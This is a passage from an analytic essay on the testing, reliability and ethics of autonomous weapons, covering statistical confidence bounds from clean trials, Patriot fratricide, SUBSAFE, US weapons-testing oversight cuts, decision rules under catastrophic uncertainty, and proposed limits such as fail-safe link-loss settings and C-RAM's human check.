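Incident records show failures that have already happened, so nobody has to imagine them. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than deaths. Patriot had a long record of them. Scharre notes that its batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training before 2003. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to properly fix the known weakness of the friend-or-foe signals.

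Public incident records need checking. The AI Incident Database has entries for both Patriot shootdowns, with press articles attached, such as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). One entry's title attributes the missile to the Air Force, although the Army operated it. According to the other title, the F/A-18's pilot died "upon approval to fire", but in Scharre's account nobody had decided to fire.

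### How many clean trials are enough

If a weapon fails in a fraction p of encounters, the chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, though the true rate may be far lower.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at fifty trials a day |
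|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 20 months |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | About 164 years |

A single failure during testing raises the third figure from 30,000 trials to about 47,000. Even a good weapon can easily fail once. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000 encounters, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

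The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose engineers fly the weapon past a truck 100 times and record 300 images on each flight. They have 30,000 images, but if the weapon's classifications within a flight tend to be right or wrong together, they have little more than 100 independent trials, which gives an upper bound of about 3%. Simulation can supply millions of flights cheaply, but they all rely on the same model of conditions such as snow, so an error in that model could affect every flight.

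The bound may not hold in combat, where conditions can differ from those on the test range. For example, if the range had no snow, the model fails once in every 100 encounters in snow, and a tenth of the encounters in the war happen in snow, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 trials without a failure seemed to establish.

Software updates are a second difficulty, because trial results apply only to the version that flew. If a team updated its model as often as Project Maven's did at first, six times in about eight days, each version would get about 67 trials at fifty a day, enough for an upper bound of 4.5%. Engineers can replay old recordings through each new version, which catches many faults quickly. If an update only corrects a map, most of the earlier evidence still holds. But retraining the model can change its output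 for any image, including kinds of image that nobody recorded.

The third difficulty is that a weapon has enemies who look for its weaknesses. Scharre contrasts this with a nuclear power plant, where everyone wants the plant to run safely. Suppose that a model mistakes a certain kind of load for a gun turret, and that one vehicle in 10,000 carries such a load. In random trials, the mistake will appear about once in 10,000 encounters. But an enemy who discovers it can put the same load on every bus in the area, and so control how often the weapon makes the mistake.

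### Two million encounters

Even a failure rate that testers have truly established says little until someone multiplies it by the number of encounters. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and two million encounters, the expected number of errors is

2,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 200

In a large air campaign, two million observations of friendly aircraft by air-defense units is a realistic figure. The Defense Science Board said that Patriot units in Iraq could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. It gave no calculation, but 60 units and 41,000 flights make 2.46 million pairs of a unit and a flight. The number of observations could be lower, because each unit saw only some of the flights, or higher, because an aircraft could pass the same radar more than once.

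Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. If there were two million encounters, that is about one shootdown per million. To reduce the expected number to one in every ten wars of that size, the rate would have to fall to one in 20 million. Demonstrating that rate would take 60 million trials without a shootdown, more than any armed force can run with real aircraft.

Reducing the number of encounters is much easier. The board recommended safe return corridors, routes on which friendly aircraft can fly home without being fired at. If corridors kept nine in ten flights away from the batteries, the 200 expected errors would fall to 20 without any change to the software.

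### Normal accidents and safe submarines

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened as it should but stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, with some 2,000 alarms in the control room, needed eight minutes to find the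 closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Each fault was ordinary, but an engineer drawing a fault tree beforehand would be unlikely to have included a paper tag covering a light.

Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and concludes that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time. That is true but leaves open how long. A 1% chance of disaster each year means a 63% chance over a century, while a 0.01% chance each year means about 1%. A government would have good reason to pay for the lower risk, even though disaster is eventually inevitable at either rate.

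In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to run hazardous operations with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people in these high-reliability organisations treat small errors as warnings and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough near-accidents to side mostly with Perrow.

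The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the strongest example for the other side. The Navy created it in response to the 1963 sinking of the USS *Thresher*, which killed 129 men. It covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let the submarine surface if water gets in. For these parts, the Navy requires documentary proof of each material, weld and test. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told a congressional committee that his office held authority over the programme's technical requirements. A manager whose submarine is behind schedule therefore can't simply waive them.

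Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, one every three years. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, lacked full certification. A court of inquiry could not determine why it sank, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. An article in the Congressional Record (1999) mentions leaking valves that had limited the *Scorpion* to a depth of 300 feet.

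If an average of eighty certified submarines served in each of the past 63 years, they completed about 5,000 submarine-years without a loss. By the 3/n rule, the loss rate could still be as high as one in about 1,700 submarine-years, or one loss every 21 years for a fleet of eighty. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines since 1963, so the improvement is surely real, though newer designs and better training probably account for some of it.

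Submarines are complex and tightly coupled, so their safety record counts against the most pessimistic reading of Perrow. Maintaining that record takes constant effort. gCaptain's *Did sabotage stall the Navy’s newest nuclear aircraft carrier* reports that the president of the Newport News shipyard said some welders had knowingly broken the welding rules on submarines and aircraft carriers. The Pentagon's inspector general was still checking the oversight of SUBSAFE maintenance on three submarines more than sixty years after the programme began (DOW IG, 2026).

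Only part of this approach carries over to autonomous weapons. Unlike a submarine hull, an autonomous weapon faces adversaries who look for ways around its safeguards, and a software update can change its behaviour. The Navy also succeeded by certifying a few functions very thoroughly. A weapons programme could do the same for the parts that keep a weapon within its set boundaries, receive an abort order and end the mission on time, but not for a trained model, because nobody can list every image the model will have to process.

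### Testing capacity in the United States

After scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

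The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The figure of 126 comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's breakdown by division adds up to 89 for May 2025, so the two totals apparently count different things. By the larger count, the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six, then back to about four as it regained some posts. Breaking Defense adds that programmes left the list for several reasons, including cancellations, mergers and decisions that they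 no longer needed oversight.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who assess individual weapons said they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They also thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have affected their judgement, but they were also well placed to know which tests were no longer being monitored.

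The gap is widest for the weapons the Pentagon develops fastest. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route to the field. Staff feared the armed services could use that route to avoid tests.

Outsiders can now see less of what the office finds. By the end of July 2026, it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also cited a fiscal 2026 law requiring him to request enough money for the office to do its work.

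The Pentagon's responsible AI team is also understaffed. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, and by April the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which cites another GAO study.

For that study, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A team that looks properly will usually find some risks, and a few of the projects were at an early stage, so this is not in itself a bad sign. It is more worrying that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring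 the system after deployment, when failures too rare to show up in testing would first appear.

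## How much weight the worst case should carry

After testing a weapon, a government may know fairly well how often the weapon makes ordinary mistakes but know very little about how likely it is to fail disastrously. The government still has to decide whether to use it.

Consider an invented campaign. If people approve every strike, the armed force expects 100 wrongful deaths. If it delegates targeting to autonomous weapons, it expects 60, except that with probability p the whole fleet fails together and kills 20,000. The expected number of deaths under delegation is

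60 × (1 − p) + 20,000 × p = 60 + 19,940p

This equals 100 when p is 40 ÷ 19,940, or about 0.2%, which is one campaign in 500.

### Four decision rules

A government that minimises expected harm would delegate whenever it believed p was below 0.2%. It would treat 20,000 deaths in one campaign as no worse than 20,000 deaths spread over many.

A government following the maximin rule would choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In this example, human approval results in 100 deaths at worst, so the government would keep it even if p were one in a billion.

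The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes something less absolute in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He would take special precautions against possible catastrophes, and he would spend money to keep open the option of later preventing harms that are irreversible and poorly understood. One way to apply this is to count the 20,000 deaths as 60,000, because the town that suffered them might never recover and the attack could widen the war. The break-even point then falls to about one campaign in 1,500.

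A government could also accept the weapon once its risk falls below a set level, much as regulators do with bridges and medicines. In the table, that level is a p of 1 in 5,000.

| Rule | p is 1 in 10,000 | p is 1 in 1,000 | Nobody can estimate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected harm | Delegate (62 expected deaths) | Delegate (80) | No answer |
| Avoid the worst outcome | Keep human approval | Keep human approval | Keep human approval |
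| Take precautions against catastrophe | Delegate | Keep human approval | Keep human approval while learning more |
| Accept below a set level | Delegate | Keep human approval | Keep human approval until someone shows that p is low enough |

If p were 1 in 100, delegation would result in about 259 expected deaths, and a government following any of these rules would keep people in charge.

Keeping human approval for now also preserves an option of the kind Sunstein describes, because a government could still delegate later, while 20,000 deaths would be irreversible. If p is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, delegating at once would result in an average of about 161 deaths per campaign, compared with 100 if the government never delegated. If further study would reveal which value is correct, a government that waited for the answer and then chose the option with fewer expected deaths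 would average 81 deaths in later campaigns.

### Why p matters more than ordinary accuracy

Even if engineers eliminated all 60 deaths from ordinary mistakes, the break-even value of p would rise only from 0.2% to 0.5%. An error in estimating p can matter far more. If p is 1% instead of 0.1%, expected deaths rise from 80 to 259. With p at 0.1%, ordinary deaths would have to quadruple to about 240 to cause the same increase.

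Experience is unlikely to settle how probable a catastrophe is, because it would take about 1,500 campaigns without one to show with 95% confidence that the risk per campaign is below 0.2%.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein considers what to do when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. If experts can at least agree on a range for p, comparing it with the break-even point of 0.2% may be enough to decide whether to delegate. If the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, every value in it is below 0.2%, so delegation has the lower expected harm. If the range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the break-even point falls inside it, and the comparison cannot show which option has the lower expected harm.

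Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary to treat every value in such a range as equally likely, and the example supports him. If all values of p between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely, delegation leads to about 161 expected deaths. But one could just as reasonably spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that p is as likely to be below 1 in 1,000 as above it. Delegation then leads to about 103 expected deaths, almost the same as human approval.

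Maximin avoids the problem because it ignores probabilities. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein nevertheless called it "a terrible idea" for most regulation, since it can sacrifice large benefits to prevent something very unlikely. He thinks it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting an argument by John Rawls, would use it when the threat is realistic, there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about what the safer option gives up.

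A fleet-wide failure meets the first two conditions but not the third, because 40 lives in every campaign are not a small loss. Sunstein relaxes the third condition and asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much would be lost by avoiding it. In the example, the catastrophe kills 200 times as many people as human approval does, and avoiding it means losing 40 lives per campaign. Many people would accept that loss to avoid a single hazard. But Sunstein also asks readers to imagine a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 such hazards. A force that accepted the loss of 40 lives to avoid each of 50 hazards would lose 2,000 people in every campaign.

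Perrow, who thought serious accidents were inevitable in some systems, also looked for a way to judge technologies without precise probabilities, by weighing their potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives. CAIDA's *normal accidents* quotes the closing lines of his book *Normal Accidents*, which call for abandoning some systems, redesigning others "regardless of short-run costs" and regulating others despite the flaws of regulation. He would also distrust a low estimate of the probability of catastrophe if it relied on many layers of safeguards. According to the publisher's summary of his book, extra safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident, and tests of a new safety system helped to cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

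Perrow's method distinguishes between weapons that a single rule about autonomy would treat alike. A drone that hunts radars for a day over thousands of miles could do enormous damage, and a drone that asks permission before each shot is often an acceptable substitute. A gun that shoots down missiles just before they hit a ship can do much less damage, and without it the ship could be lost. But the method depends on judging the alternatives accurately. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power, an example that Sunstein says now looks badly out of date. Coal, one of the alternatives, kills many people through air pollution even when nothing goes wrong.

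### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons starts from how frightened people behave. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and may die if he waits. A machine can wait because its owner can accept losing it. Arkin also expects machines to be free of anger and of the tendency to interpret new information as evidence of an expected attack, which misled the crew of the USS *Vincennes*. In his view, as *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) summarises it, using such machines is justified if fewer lives would be lost than with human fighters.

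The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that opponents compare these weapons with an imagined soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research show that real people are biased, tired and afraid, especially in combat. In Heller's view, compassion does not make up for these flaws, because anger and stress do more harm than compassion does good, and compassion can itself lead to bad decisions. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever will.

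Heller is right that machines should be judged against real soldiers. The human record includes the *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner and the massacre at My Lai, and a government that ignored them would set the standard for machines too high. But some of the advantages that he and Arkin describe come from moving the soldier out of danger, which doesn't require taking the decision away from him. Someone operating a checkpoint robot from ten kilometres away can also wait to see whether an approaching car stops. The people who choose target profiles and label training pictures have biases too, though they usually have more time and less reason to be afraid than soldiers in combat.

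The comparison also leaves out human approval assisted by software. If a program that warns of nearby civilians cut the deaths under human approval from 100 to 50, delegation, with 60 deaths, would be worse even if p were zero. Scharre calls such teams of people and machines "centaurs" and prefers them wherever possible. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest where people cannot take part because there is no time or no radio link.

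*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that a state must deploy autonomous weapons once they match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop at obeying the laws of war, since fewer soldiers would then suffer psychological harm or carry guilt for killing. Those benefits are real, but a measured average can miss rare catastrophes. The campaigns so far would probably include only ordinary mistakes, so the fleet in the example would seem to cause 60 deaths per campaign even if the true expected figure were 259.

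A weapon's performance in familiar conditions is a poor guide to its performance in unfamiliar ones. Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may do better than people under normal conditions, but warns that they are brittle and may "fail badly" in other conditions. In 2015 Simpson and Müller thought that software might, within about ten years, reliably tell armoured vehicles from ordinary ones by their heat and shape. In 2024 Project Maven's software still struggled to identify tanks in snow. A government that had compared the software with soldiers only in good weather would not know how the two compare in snow, where soldiers probably do worse too.

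### Whose risk goes up

Even if a new weapon reduces total deaths, the people exposed to it may have a fair complaint. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. One policy halves the risk for everybody, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 expected deaths but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Those million people could object that the government had made them less safe for the benefit of others.

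Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using an autonomous weapon, rather than letting a government decide by adding up deaths. The weapon must expose civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. If the weapon meets both conditions, they think it is fair even though the attacker's soldiers gain the most, because the civilians gain too. They reject the view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own troops.

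The risk of a rare catastrophe makes the first condition harder to meet than they suggest. In the invented campaign, p is 0.1% and a million civilians live in the war zone, 200,000 of them in a city and the rest in the countryside. Ordinary mistakes are spread evenly, but a fleet-wide failure would cause all of its 20,000 deaths in the city.

| Group | Risk with human approval | Risk with delegation |
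|---|---|---|
| City | 100 in a million | 160 in a million |
| Countryside | 100 in a million | 60 in a million |
| Everyone | 100 in a million | 80 in a million |

Delegation is expected to save 20 lives, but the people in the city are 60% more likely to die. They are in the same position as Lenman's million. Simpson and Müller accept that whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it, so by their own standard the government should not use the fleet over the city. The government could still use the fleet in the countryside if it could make sure a failure would not reach the city.

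A weapon that outperforms an unaided soldier still fails the second condition if human approval assisted by software is feasible and safer than full delegation.

### When refusing to delegate is the danger

The analysis so far has assumed that requiring human approval leads to at most 100 additional deaths. That assumption is unrealistic if an enemy can attack faster than people can respond, as in a saturation attack, where the attacker sends more weapons at once than the defender can handle. If 40 missiles approach a ship within two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the officer can approve only 12. The other 28 arrive unopposed. The officer could approve all 40 interceptions with one button, but that would differ little from automatic mode.

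Suppose that refusing to delegate adds a 1% chance of a defeat in which 30,000 people die. Human approval now leads to about 400 expected deaths, and the break-even value of p rises from 0.2% to 1.7%. Maximin now favors delegating, because 30,000 deaths are worse than 20,000. If an analyst then lowered the estimate for defeat to 15,000, a government following maximin would have to reverse its decision again. That makes the rule a poor guide when both options have a disastrous worst case and nobody can estimate the death tolls well.

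Strict precaution has a similar problem. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that the principle's strongest forms forbid both action and inaction, since both create risks. A government that had to prove its choice safe could neither field the fleet nor go without it.

The danger of a saturation attack is a good reason to let machines intercept missiles, but it does not justify every kind of delegation. Automatic guns on the ship would remove much of the risk of defeat. Because they fire only at nearby objects in the air, their worst case is far smaller than that of a fleet of autonomous weapons that hunts vehicles across a province. An advocate of such a fleet would have to show that it prevents a defeat that automatic defences and human-approved strikes could not.

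Supporters of autonomous weapons often add that rivals will build them anyway. To test this claim with the same invented numbers, suppose p is 0.5% and a country faces the 1% chance of defeat only when its rival has autonomous weapons and it does not.

| Who adopts | Expected deaths for the country |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 100 |
| Only the rival | 400 |
| Both sides | 160 |

In this case the rival's adoption justifies the country's own, since 160 is less than 400. But the country would have done better still if neither had adopted, and so would the rival if it faces the same figures. The table therefore also supports an agreement that both sides can verify. However, it assumes that copying the rival's weapon removes the chance of defeat. If a rival used autonomous drones to massacre its own protesters, another country would not become safer by buying the same drones. If the threat were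 thousands of attack drones, interceptors might protect the country better than attack drones of its own.

Simpson and Müller answer that agreement is possible, since many states gave up anti-personnel landmines in the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the example has become weaker since Simpson and Müller wrote in 2015. In 2025, five members that border Russia decided to leave the treaty because of the Russian threat. Landmines show that many countries can give up a useful weapon for decades, but that some will want it back when they feel threatened by a neighbour outside the agreement.

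### Objections that better performance cannot answer

Greater accuracy would address the complaint that machines misidentify civilians, but some objections to delegating targeting to machines would apply even to a weapon that caused fewer deaths than people do.

One argument concerns responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try. As Simpson and Müller recount the argument, the designers could not predict what a system that learns would do, the commander did not order the crime, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that armies must not use weapons whose killings will routinely leave nobody responsible. Even if such a weapon made only one mistake in a million attacks, a court would have nobody to try for that mistake.

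Simpson and Müller reply with the case of child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed and led him are responsible. Likewise, officers and politicians who deploy a machine unfit for the task are responsible for what it does. This reply works well when they knew, or should have known, that the machine was unfit.

A weapon can also fail when everyone had good reason to trust it. Simpson and Müller compare such failures to the collapse of a sound bridge in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years. They call the reliability that morality requires of a system its tolerance level. Regulators must set this level, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon within its limits. If they all do this and the weapon still kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame. The owner can still owe compensation, just as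 the maker of a useful medicine may owe it for a rare side effect.

The comparison with a bridge holds only if somebody has measured the risk. A government that fielded the hypothetical fleet while only hoping that p was below 0.2% could not call 20,000 deaths a blameless accident. The law could also make someone liable for every wrongful killing, whether or not anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller think this might greatly reduce such deaths by giving people a reason to prevent them. Any answer to the responsibility objection would therefore come from law rather than engineering. Heller thinks critics overstate the problem and finds no significant difference in criminal responsibility between soldiers and autonomous weapons.

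The objection from dignity is harder to answer. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. Heller replies that a person has already decided to kill, and the weapon only carries out the rules people gave it. But Heyns wanted a person to "decide afresh" each time, and someone who enters "armed men in this valley" as the target has not considered any particular man.

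Artillery crews who fire at a square on a map have not done so either. In a book chapter, Leveringhaus likewise finds that some common ethical arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones. Ethik und Militär's *Is There a Right to Use Military Force Below the Threshold* calls the appeal to dignity "perhaps more rhetorical than substantial" unless someone defines the term.

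Sparrow concedes part of this in *Robots and Respect* (2016). If autonomous weapons are only a means people use to kill, then whether they show disrespect for an enemy depends largely on convention. He thinks that is still enough to support a ban. Simpson and Müller expect the convention to change as robots become familiar, as happened with artillery and self-checkout machines. The comparison with shops is poor, because customers got used to the machines by using them, while people under a drone would get used to it by being hunted. A convention can also justify a law. The laws of war forbid soldiers to mutilate the dead because doing so expresses contempt, even though it causes the dead no pain.

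Anyone who would refuse delegation on grounds of dignity alone has to accept the extra deaths that result. If p were zero in the invented campaign, refusing would mean 40 more wrongful deaths. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that many people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a person to a lower risk of being killed by a robot. A government would have some reason to respect that preference if the civilians in the war zone shared it. Otherwise, it would be hard to justify letting 40 of them die to protect their dignity.

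Better performance could strengthen one objection. Heller thinks the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons is that they make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their soldiers die. He adds that critics understate this argument, since a weapon that also spares civilians removes another reason not to fight. If a government cuts wrongful deaths from 100 to 60 per campaign but fights five campaigns instead of three, it still causes 300 wrongful deaths. Heller regards this as an objection to modern warfare in general, because most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, which is true but does not reduce the deaths in the additional wars.

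## Limits proposed by defenders of restricted delegation

Defenders of restricted delegation would let a weapon choose its own targets only for certain tasks, and only within limits that people set before launch. They make their strongest cases for defence against fast missiles, for fighting in places without civilians, and for attacks on military equipment when jamming has cut the radio link.

### Where a machine might choose

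The argument for delegating missile defence is that a crew could not approve every interception fast enough to keep up with a large salvo. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire under supervision without waiting for approval. He considers them clearly valuable, and notes that armed forces use them narrowly, to protect ships, bases and vehicles with people inside, and against objects rather than people. The crew can also disable the weapon by hand, and controls it through cables that an enemy cannot jam. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law to keep people in targeting decisions, but would exempt defences that must act without any delay.

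Scharre also wrote in 2016 that armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully under the sea, if they restricted the weapons enough in time and space. The US Navy had such a weapon in the Cold War, the Mark 60 CAPTOR mine. According to *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, the mine lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at any it detected, but ignored surface ships. Deveraux also quotes Robert Sparrow, an opponent of autonomous weapons, who accepts that a weapon unable to recognise surrender could still be ethical in roles where the question seldom arises.

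Almost all civilians at sea are on the surface. In 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning, and a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,100 civilians. Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, recalls that treaties between the world wars tried to restore the old restrictions on attacking merchant ships, which the United States had supported but then abandoned in its submarine campaign against Japan. A mine like CAPTOR avoids this problem as long as its owner leaves surface ships off the target list.

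Deveraux argues for letting drones attack equipment when jamming cuts off radio contact with their operators. He imagines them hunting for air-defence radars, rocket launchers and command posts deep in enemy territory. As a precedent, he cites artillery shells that the US Army fired in Iraq in 2003. Each shell released two small munitions on parachutes, which scanned a circle about 150 metres across and fired down at any vehicle they detected. The munitions destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. But the gunners had chosen that circle, and a drone that searches 100 square kilometres covers more than 5,000 times the area.

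Scharre is less convinced that armed forces need autonomous weapons to cope with jamming. Jam-resistant radios work over short distances, so a person in a nearby vehicle could often still approve each target. He sees even less need for autonomous weapons that attack people, since soldiers on foot move slowly enough for a defender to approve each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls jamming the strongest operational argument for taking people out of the decision, but adds that mistakes are most dangerous under jamming because nobody can recall the weapon.

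### What each limit prevents

Limiting target types reduces the number of objects a weapon could attack by mistake. A drone that may attack only tracked vehicles should not attack buses, though it could still hit a bulldozer or a friendly tank. Looser descriptions cover far more civilians. Deveraux suggests that drones watching an enemy supply route might attack any group of three or more vehicles. That description would also fit an aid convoy or three families leaving a village together in separate cars.

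A limit on area keeps the weapon away from places where its commander expects civilians. In 2018 the American delegation to the UN described a strict version, in which the weapon operates only inside an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. The delegation compared this to shelling the same ground with artillery. The limit fails if false navigation signals give the weapon the wrong location, or if civilians enter the area after launch.

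A limit on duration leaves less time for such changes, though a short mission can still go wrong in its first minute. In the 1990s the US Air Force developed and successfully tested a small munition that could search for vehicles by itself. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary whom Deveraux quotes, says the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended engagements, especially on longer missions over wider areas.

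A cap on the number of attacks limits the harm even when nobody understands why the weapon is failing. But a cap of one attack per drone still allows a hundred drones to make a hundred attacks. Launching fewer drones limits the total more reliably than a cap for the whole group, which requires the drones to keep a shared count by radio that jamming would interrupt.

A recall order requires a working communications link and someone who knows there is a reason to send it. Deveraux acknowledges that some strikes could happen without anyone being aware of them. If one of those strikes were a mistake, the commander would not know to recall the weapon before it made another.

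A weapon can deactivate itself without a communications link, either through a timer that disarms it or a battery that runs down until the fuse no longer works. But if 2% of these mechanisms fail, 500 drones will leave about ten live warheads on the ground. Drones that destroy themselves in the air leave fewer, but they have to do so away from people.

A switch or cable that physically cuts power to the weapon works even if an enemy has taken control of its software. Someone has to be nearby to use it, which is easy on a warship but impossible with a drone 40 kilometres away. That person also needs time to reach the switch, and at Lohatla the gun had finished firing within two seconds.

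Requiring new approval after a software change stops an armed force from relying on tests of an older version. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that, before winning a contract, a company must supply a document for each system listing its training data, its known failures and the conditions in which nobody should use it. A reviewer could then check whether an update made the document out of date. If a team retrains its model every night, the approval rule will either delay urgent fixes or become a formality. Unchanged software may also be unsafe in a new place, so moving a weapon from desert to snow should require new approval too.

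### When the radio link fails

Scharre describes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its operators.

| Setting | May it attack targets that a person has already approved? | May it use lethal force to defend itself? | May it attack new targets it finds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No, only jamming or other non-lethal measures | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, in a limited and proportionate way | No |
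| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If an operator tells an armed drone to destroy a particular bridge and the link fails on the way, the drone may still destroy the bridge under any of these settings. If a radar-guided gun starts tracking it, a fail-safe drone can jam the radar, while a fail-dangerous one can fire at the gun. Only a fail-deadly drone could attack a column of lorries it passes.

"Fail-safe" is therefore a relative term. If a ceasefire begins after the link fails, a fail-safe drone will still destroy the bridge. To prevent that, an operator would need a stricter setting that makes the drone abandon its mission and fly home when the link fails.

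The settings also let an enemy influence the drone by jamming it. Jamming makes a fail-safe drone less useful, so the enemy has a reason to do it. Jamming gives a fail-deadly drone more freedom to attack, so an enemy might avoid jamming it, but a storm or a broken antenna would give the drone the same freedom.

Scharre thinks a limited fail-dangerous setting might be justified, but doubts that armed forces need offensive weapons that fail deadly. Bell would also permit limited autonomous responses without a communications link, under strict conditions programmed beforehand. That seems a reasonable compromise in wartime, but in peacetime even permission to act in self-defence can be too much freedom. The imaginary patrol boat that killed eleven sailors in a disputed strait acted only in self-defence, and a government that wants to avoid an accidental war could reasonably accept losing a few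 boats.

### C-RAM's separate human check

C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, automates almost everything except the permission to fire. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. If both are true, the person presses a button, and the system aims and fires.

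Scharre uses C-RAM to distinguish three jobs that people do in an attack: operating the weapon, judging whether the attack is right, and stopping it when something goes wrong. Machines can often do the first job better than people. C-RAM's designers automated the aiming and left a person to stop mistakes. The person also separates one shot from the next, so a fault that produces one false target does not automatically produce ten launches.

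The benefit of having a person check the software depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Suppose the software fails to protect a friendly aircraft once in 1,000 dangerous situations, and a person with independent information misses one in ten of those errors. Both then fail once in 10,000 situations. If the person's screen relies on the same radar track that caused the software's error, the rate could stay close to one in 1,000.

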